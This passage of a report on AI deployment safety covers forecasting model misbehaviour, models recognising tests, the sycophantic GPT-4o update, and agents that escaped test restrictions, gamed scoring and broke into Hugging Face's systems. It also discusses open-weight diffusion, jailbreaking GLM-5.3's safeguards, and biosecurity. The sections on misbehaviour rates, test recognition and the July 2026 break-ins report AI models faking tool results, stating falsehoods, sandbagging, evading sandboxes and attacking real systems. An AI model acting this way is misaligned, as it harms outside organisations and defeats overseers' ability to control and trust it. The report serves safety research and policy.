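For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2, although they were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Many rates had barely changed, so assuming no change was often nearly right, while the simulation introduced errors of its own. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

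The table shows two of the better forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
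| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, simulation gave warning of a threefold increase that the simple assumption would have missed. In the last row, it suggested that a problem had almost disappeared when it had tripled, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

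To find the source of the errors, they simulated GPT-5.4 again using real conversations with GPT-5.4 instead of an older model's. Any remaining error had to come from the simulation itself, and this accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since corrected. Tools are harder to reproduce because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the real version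 from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The diagnosis is convincing, but only forecasts of later releases can show whether the repairs worked. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI used the method again before releasing Astra, running a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a prediction, and it will help show how well the method predicts behaviour only if someone compares it with what Astra does in use.

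Even a perfect match between the forecast and the "real" rate would have limited meaning, because the same grader produces both. If the grader misses a subtle deception, both figures will omit it and the forecast will look accurate. For some behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to leave out or disguise. The rate does not measure harm either, because it counts a trivial false claim and a dangerous one equally if they belong to the same category.

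### Why rare catastrophic misuse lies outside the method

OpenAI says that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, whereas a hundred million real conversations would include about ten such failures.

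A larger sample would help with rare accidents but much less with deliberate misuse. The replayed conversations come from users of an older model. Someone planning an attack may not have tried that model because it was too weak to help, or may have given up after it refused. If the new model can do more, that person will ask it for things nobody asked of the older one. The method also replays only one reply at a time, while an attacker can rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking parts and continue over many conversations.

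Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could reveal rarer failures, but they acknowledge that it would not be enough when a new ability creates dangers that old conversations do not bring out. Developers therefore still need red-teaming and tests of dangerous capabilities, even though these are worse at predicting everyday behaviour.

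### Models that recognise tests

Models can easily recognise many of those other tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as coming from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the test records in every category, apparently from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But it labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so replaying real conversations largely removes the clues.

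A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to how people might be checking or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning was also more likely to influence the model's decisions in those tests than in simulated conversations.

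A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety when models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models would behave dangerously in use, and that a test identifies 90 of them without failing any safe ones. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%. Now suppose that most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that it identifies only 10. A fail still shows that a model is dangerous, but 90 of the 990 models that pass are also dangerous, or about 9%, compared with 10% before testing.

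This problem has already affected a major release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra recognised tests more often. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. OpenAI added that it would probably be unable to tell if the model secretly tried to do badly on a test. These statements mean that Astra's good results are weak evidence that it is safe, though they do not mean that it is dangerous.

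Models' ability to recognize tests is one cause of the gap that Bengio and colleagues describe between test scores and real-world risk. They also report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which can earn them high scores for abilities they lack. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap partly to tests that cover too few of the ways people use a model and often rely on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures.

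The gap can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as the Active Site trial suggested for models with expert-level scores on written questions.

People outside the companies can seldom measure the gap because they lack records of real use. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. So outside auditors could roughly predict common misbehaviour, but they would still depend on the developer to publish the real rates.

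### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's pre-release review.

OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious use and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also tried the model, and OpenAI compared it with the existing version in a trial with a small share of users. The test scores were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured whether the model agreed with users too much, although its researchers were already studying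 related problems.

Some staff thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and recognised the problem within two days. It then changed the model's instructions as a temporary fix, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial probably measured approval accurately. Users liked the replies, but that was a poor sign of whether the replies were good for them. Relying on approval had also helped cause the problem, because the update's training gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A larger trial that also measured approval would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

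OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for excessive agreement, consider blocking a release over problems of personality or deception, and give more weight to the judgement of people who try a model. It also planned to let some volunteers use certain models early. Deployment simulation might have helped too, because the behaviour was common. But it would have worked only if the grader had counted flattery as misbehaviour.

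### The break-ins of July 2026

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI released a model whose faults it had failed to measure. In July 2026, AI agents caused harm during testing. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of difficult problems, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

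An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, in case it rejected those answers.

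The effort was pointless, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check how an agent reached its answer. The test could therefore have overstated the agents' ability to solve the problems, and nobody could have learned of the break-in from the score. OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, and had much less information about what they would do when a problem seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other.

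OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert followed on 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face suspected the attacker came from a leading AI laboratory. On 20 July, about a week after the main attack, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

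OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

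In these cases, the Claude models did harm partly because they believed that real companies were part of an exercise. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test than it would in real use. Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that a target was real. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real but found reasons to reject it. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This may show that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison.

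Both companies had tested their models without some of the safeguards used in their public products, to measure the models' full abilities. This is sensible only if the test environment can contain those abilities, and nobody knows in advance whether it can. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and said it would monitor tests continuously and check its contractors more carefully. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

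*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, a few weeks after the break-ins, the US government finished a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. The government had ordered the scheme in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The tests measure how well a model can attack, as ExploitGym does. OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the public version would have been much less likely to attack those systems. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the test's success there is weak evidence that it would predict a different kind of failure.

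## Why control is harder once a technology has spread

OpenAI could undo its over-agreeable GPT-4o update in about a day because it ran every copy of the model. Developers who discover a serious fault no longer have that option after diffusion, which is the spread of a technology to so many holders that no single one can withdraw it. Diffusion weakens control in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

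### How developers lose control

The simplest problem is that nobody can recall a technology once it has spread. In 1952, the retired physician Paul-Félix Armand-Delille infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear the rabbits from his walled estate west of Paris. The virus got out, killed most of the wild rabbits in France within about two years, and spread to neighbouring countries. Nobody can recall an open-weight AI model either once it has been released. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also can no longer monitor use, ban users or repair safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out.

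As more people get a technology, it also becomes harder to know who has it. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI identified the strain as one that laboratories had long shared for research. To trace the source, it had to collect more than 1,000 samples from about 20 laboratories. The developer of a downloadable AI model has no list of holders to start from. When one holder shows restraint, the others also do not have to follow. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were improving their open-weight models at cybersecurity tasks while some American developers slowed their releases because of security risks.

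Falling costs open a technology to people who could not afford it before. A letter of synthetic DNA cost several dollars around 2000 and now costs roughly ten cents or less. AISI compared two AI models on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The necessary hardware also gets cheaper. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models of a year or less before.

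Users also come to depend on a technology, which is the entrenchment behind the Collingridge dilemma. American farmers plant genetically modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soya bean and cotton land. If researchers found a serious fault in these varieties, seed companies would need time to grow enough alternative seed. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Businesses like open-weight models partly because the provider cannot change or discontinue them, but this also means the provider cannot withdraw them if someone finds a serious fault.

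Finally, published knowledge remains available, even when it was published to protect people. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the updated browser reaches users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

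### Publishing dangerous biology

Biologists have argued for two decades about whether to publish work that could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. In October 2005, American researchers published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed an estimated 50 million people. A second paper described how a team had rebuilt the virus in a high-containment laboratory. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers shortly beforehand and supported publication. Supporters expected the work to show what had made the virus so deadly and to help researchers test drugs and vaccines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

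The board had to judge the papers by the skills and prices of 2005, when far fewer laboratories could have used the sequence than could now. Many people have some immunity from later, related strains, which has reduced the danger. But publication cannot be reversed when conditions change, so reviewers have to consider what readers will be able to do decades later.

In 2018, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta described making the horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company, for about $100,000. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Evans argued that experts already knew such a synthesis was possible, that a demonstration would settle the question for policymakers, and that the virus might lead to a safer vaccine. The journal's reviewers of dual-use research agreed that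 the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics answered that adequate vaccines existed and that the paper gave useful practical knowledge to anyone hoping to recreate smallpox.

News of the experiment had already shown that the synthesis was feasible, so withholding the paper could not have kept that secret. It could still have limited access to the practical details. Evans's argument is therefore stronger for announcing the result than for publishing the details.

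Publishing only part of a study requires some way to give the rest to people who need it. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked two journals to omit details from studies in which researchers, including Ron Fouchier, had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Officials found no workable way to share the details selectively. The board changed its advice after the researchers revised the papers, and both appeared in full in 2012. By then, reviewers and editors had copies of the manuscripts, so even a firm refusal to publish would have come after the details had begun to spread. Funders can act before anyone has done the experiment.

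### How far open-weight models lag behind

Some AI developers keep their best models closed, which delays the spread of a new ability until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this delay as the time since the first publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the best open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

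The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an Epoch AI index that combines the results of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

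Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
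| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, two open-weight models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some of the shorter estimates are too short. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score higher than their general ability would justify. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance. None of these estimates includes companies' unreleased models, which may have reached the same scores earlier.

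The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026.

An open-weight model may acquire a particular dangerous ability before its overall score catches up with those of leading models, and the timing of that ability matters most for safety. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could, like Mythos, build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable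 open-weight model for cyberattacks.

### What the lag means for safeguards on closed models

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to plan a certain attack, and its developer's safeguards block every attempt to misuse it. If open models lag closed ones by six months, attackers can download a model with the same ability six months later. The closed model's safeguards still work, but they no longer keep that ability from anyone with the hardware to run the open model. They still prevent misuse of any abilities the closed model has gained since then.

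Safeguards on the open-weight models add little delay. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

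A developer's last real chance to control an open-weight model is therefore when it decides whether to publish the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai briefly delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. In August, the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release testing (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

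### Screening DNA orders

Someone who has a virus's sequence, whether from a paper or a chatbot, usually still needs a company to make the DNA. Many companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening is a physical point of control that software lacks, but in tests it has let through many orders it should have stopped.

In 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 shipped them. No law required the companies to refuse. Even much better screening might not be enough if a customer refused by one company can try another. If each of 38 companies independently had a 95% chance of refusing a dangerous order, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.95³⁸, or about 14%. A shared system for reporting suspicious orders would improve these odds, because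 the first company to refuse could alert the others.

AI creates a further problem because it can design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The journal *Science* published the study while a biosecurity organisation controlled access to the sensitive data. Officials had lacked this kind of arrangement in the bird flu dispute.

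The rules have not kept up with these findings. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, a presidential order called for a revised version within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. British screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it in early 2026. National laws would still not cover suppliers in other countries. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on their own machines, which would need built-in screening.

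### Computing power and training data

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

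Despite this sevenfold difference, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese and about three months behind. The restrictions may still have helped, because the lag might have been shorter without them. Developers can make up for a lack of chips by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had done this with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, but nobody has proved it, and Z.ai did not reply to Axios. Chip controls are also much less useful once a model has been released, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one.

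Removing hazardous material from the training data is a more promising safeguard for open-weight models, since users cannot simply switch it off. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI trained models without texts on dangerous biology. The models did poorly on questions about that subject, but their performance on other subjects did not suffer. Their knowledge of dangerous biology remained largely poor even after the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about it.

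However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 160 times as many, and a larger model may work out more of what its developer removed. Filtering has been less durable in a model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, but other researchers restored part of the missing ability through further training.

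All this depends on every capable developer choosing to filter. One that does not can supply everyone else.

### Where spread stopped or went into reverse

The phase-out of CFCs shows that governments can withdraw a technology after it has spread around the world. People in almost every country used CFCs, but a few chemical companies produced most of the supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could therefore regulate the producers instead of millions of users. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and created a fund to help poorer ones switch. Substitutes became available, and every country eventually joined the protocol.

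The treaty also kept working despite cheating, because scientists could detect the banned gases in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although its production should have ended worldwide by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen by 2019. But the treaty could only stop the production of CFCs, not remove those already in the atmosphere, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to take until about 2066 to recover.

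Heritable gene editing is a case of restraint after the basic tool had spread. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was later born from the experiment. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he planned similar work but did not go ahead. By late 2025, nobody besides He had announced the birth of an edited child.

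Thousands of laboratories could edit genes throughout this period, so the restraint applied to one use of the technology, editing embryos to start a pregnancy. Brey calls this the application level. This use requires embryos, a fertility clinic and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, which gives many people a chance to refuse or report it. However, He Jiankui kept his work largely secret until after the twins whose embryos he had edited were born, so detection came too late for them. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos instead, so they lose little by waiting for editing. The restraint may not last, since American start-ups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said in 2025 that they would study editing embryos to prevent disease.

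| | CFCs | Heritable gene editing | Open-weight AI | Published virus sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation is needed | A small number of manufacturers | Clinics, scientists and parents | Every capable developer, then every user | Every reader |
| Effect of stopping the supply | Ends new production | Prevents new cases | Stops newer models but leaves old ones in use | Almost none |
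| Chance of detecting a violation | High, from air samples | Moderate, often after a birth | Low on private computers | Low until someone orders DNA |
| Alternative for users | Other chemicals | Embryo testing for most couples | Closed models, with less privacy and control | Restricted access for approved researchers |

By this comparison, the Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for controlling chips and DNA synthesis than for controlling AI models and genetic sequences, because chips and synthetic DNA come from a limited number of suppliers who must keep producing them. Chip controls have fewer manufacturers to cover, but DNA suppliers can sometimes tell from an order what the customer intends to make.

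### Using the lag to strengthen defences

The argument for resilience is that if an ability will eventually reach attackers, defenders can use the time before then to make it less damaging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after deployment. In *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and urged countries to build their defences. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies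 no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use the lag in this way, since its members could search for flaws months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But finding a flaw protects no one until users install the fix, and an attacker may need only one computer without it. If a hospital has 200 computers, each with a 98% chance of having the latest update, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

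The Firefox experiment suggests that AI can make this imbalance worse. An attack cost about $1,000 to build, while over 200 million users needed the update. Openly publishing a correction used to be fairly safe because few people could turn it into an attack quickly. Firefox's makers could respond easily by shortening the time between publishing a correction and delivering it. Makers of medical devices or factory equipment can't do this as easily because their products may go years without an update.

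In biology, defenders usually need more time than the AI lag allows. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, having them ready for authorisation within a year of learning the virus's sequence, but by then the virus had spread worldwide. Resilience against an unknown pathogen therefore depends on measures that can be prepared without identifying it first, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and routine testing of sewage for new infections. These measures take years to put in place, so it would be too late to start once a closed model had shown a dangerous ability.

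People disagree about how much difference the head start made for cybersecurity. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights there was little public sign of disaster. Later in October, a wave of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by the argument, though nervously, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

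A month is a short time to judge the effects of GLM-5.3. The model also arrived after defenders had spent about five months using Mythos to find flaws, so its effects in September cannot show what an equally capable open model would have done in April. The number of disclosures in October is also hard to interpret, because it also rises when defenders find and report more flaws. Records of successful attacks and of how quickly organisations installed fixes would be better evidence.

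### The case for open release

Any restriction on open release would reduce its benefits. Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private data to its developer. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and AISI does some of its own safety research this way. But this scrutiny has limits. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

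Openness also gives people an alternative to a few large companies. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. Such competition limits what the leading companies can charge and reduces the harm any one of them could do by changing or withdrawing a service.

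The security argument for open models is that defenders need good tools as much as attackers do. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios. Project Glasswing left out almost everyone who maintains software. Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The Next Web reports a similar argument from Hugging Face, along with the reply that attackers can adapt faster than a hospital can.

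Where defenders lack staff, an open model may help attackers first. A software company with good engineers can use the same model to find flaws in its software and fix them within days. In biology, defenders who use an open model to help design a vaccine still need trials and factories. The benefits of openness are much the same for most models, while the risk comes mainly from a few dangerous abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes deciding model by model, releasing a model more widely if it passes concrete safety tests and delaying release if it does not. For an open-weight model, those tests would have to cover what users can do after removing its safeguards, since the developer cannot restore them later.

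## Rules for deciding when the evidence is weak

Tests, forecasts and trials seldom settle whether a technology is safe enough to release, so someone has to decide without knowing. Several rules exist for making that decision. They differ on whether the people who want to use the technology or the people who want to restrict it must prove their case, and on what may go ahead in the meantime.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

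The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious harm before anyone has proved it. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Asbestos companies, for example, could not have used this kind of uncertainty to resist dust controls merely by pointing out that nobody had yet proved current conditions deadly. Regulators still have to judge whether a measure is worth its cost.

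The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), written by campaigners, scientists and lawyers, is a much stronger version. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small, and does not limit precautions to cost-effective ones. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires whoever applies the principle to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

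The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers is that they hold most of the data, while the public suffers if a product turns out to be harmful. A manufacturer also controls its product and earns money while the question stays open. If the public must prove harm, it has to pay for research into someone else's product, and people may be injured for decades before the results are clear. Deaths are irreversible, whereas a manufacturer can recover from lost sales. Examining alternatives also matters, because even a small risk is hard to defend if a safer product would do the same job.

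The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* describes precaution as a "continuous variable", so a regulator can use anything from a warning label to a ban. Regulators therefore do not have to choose between the two texts above.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle should be rejected "because it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including inaction, creates some risk. A rule against creating risks without proof of safety therefore forbids every option, including both using a technology and regulating it.

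Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle*, from the Cato Institute, uses the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the limit in force in 2001 might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year, so a strong precautionary rule would require a stricter limit. But meeting that limit would raise water bills, and some households might switch to private wells that contain more arsenic. The same rule would then forbid the stricter limit. The rule seems clear only when people consider just one of the two risks.

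Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, prefers to weigh costs against benefits. The usual way to do this is to list the possible outcomes of each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results to get the option's expected value. This method treats deaths from a technology and deaths from its absence alike, and it requires people to state how much they would give up to avoid a harm. Its weakness is that it needs probabilities, and experts' estimates for laboratory-made pandemics have differed by a factor of millions.

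### Steel's reply

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that a careless version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself, but thinks a careful one can avoid this. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he builds each version from three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. Each version must be consistent, meaning that it does not also recommend against the precaution it recommends, and efficient, meaning that it favours cheaper precautions.

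A rule against anything that might kill anybody fails the consistency test when applied to arsenic, because it prohibits both the old limit and the new one. A regulator could instead act only on harms of at least 100 deaths a year for which there is good evidence. If the private wells would plausibly cause far fewer deaths than that, this narrower rule prohibits the old limit but not the new one. For efficiency, the regulator should then choose the cheapest treatment that works.

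This answers the objection that precaution can never guide a decision, but it still may not guide every decision. Closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal, and a rule broad enough to cover the dangers of both would rule out both. Someone then has to compare the two harms, much as Sunstein recommends. People also have to decide how much harm and how much evidence are enough for the rule to apply, and they could set those thresholds to get the answer they wanted.

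The remaining disagreement is whether precaution should ever overrule a cost-benefit calculation. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* counts Steel among those who think it sometimes should, and describes problems for this view. One is that a government would have to spend its whole budget to cut the risk of catastrophe from one in a billion to one in two billion if it put avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else. If it refuses, it is accepting slightly more risk in exchange for ordinary goods, and it needs a way to decide how much more to accept.

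### Permission by default

Defenders of permissionless innovation start from the opposite presumption. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that if precaution becomes the rule, people will get fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower economic growth. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach and describes permissionless innovation as freedom applied to technology.

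Part of the argument is that nobody could have listed the uses of the internet in advance, so a regulator who asked for proof of safety would have been asking about products that did not yet exist. Inventors learn what works by trying things on real users, and they fix many problems as they arise. Courts can compensate people who are hurt. A policy based on worst cases also prevents the best cases, and people don't notice the loss because they have never seen the inventions they are missing. Thierer would allow restrictions if their supporters made a compelling case that the harm would be serious.

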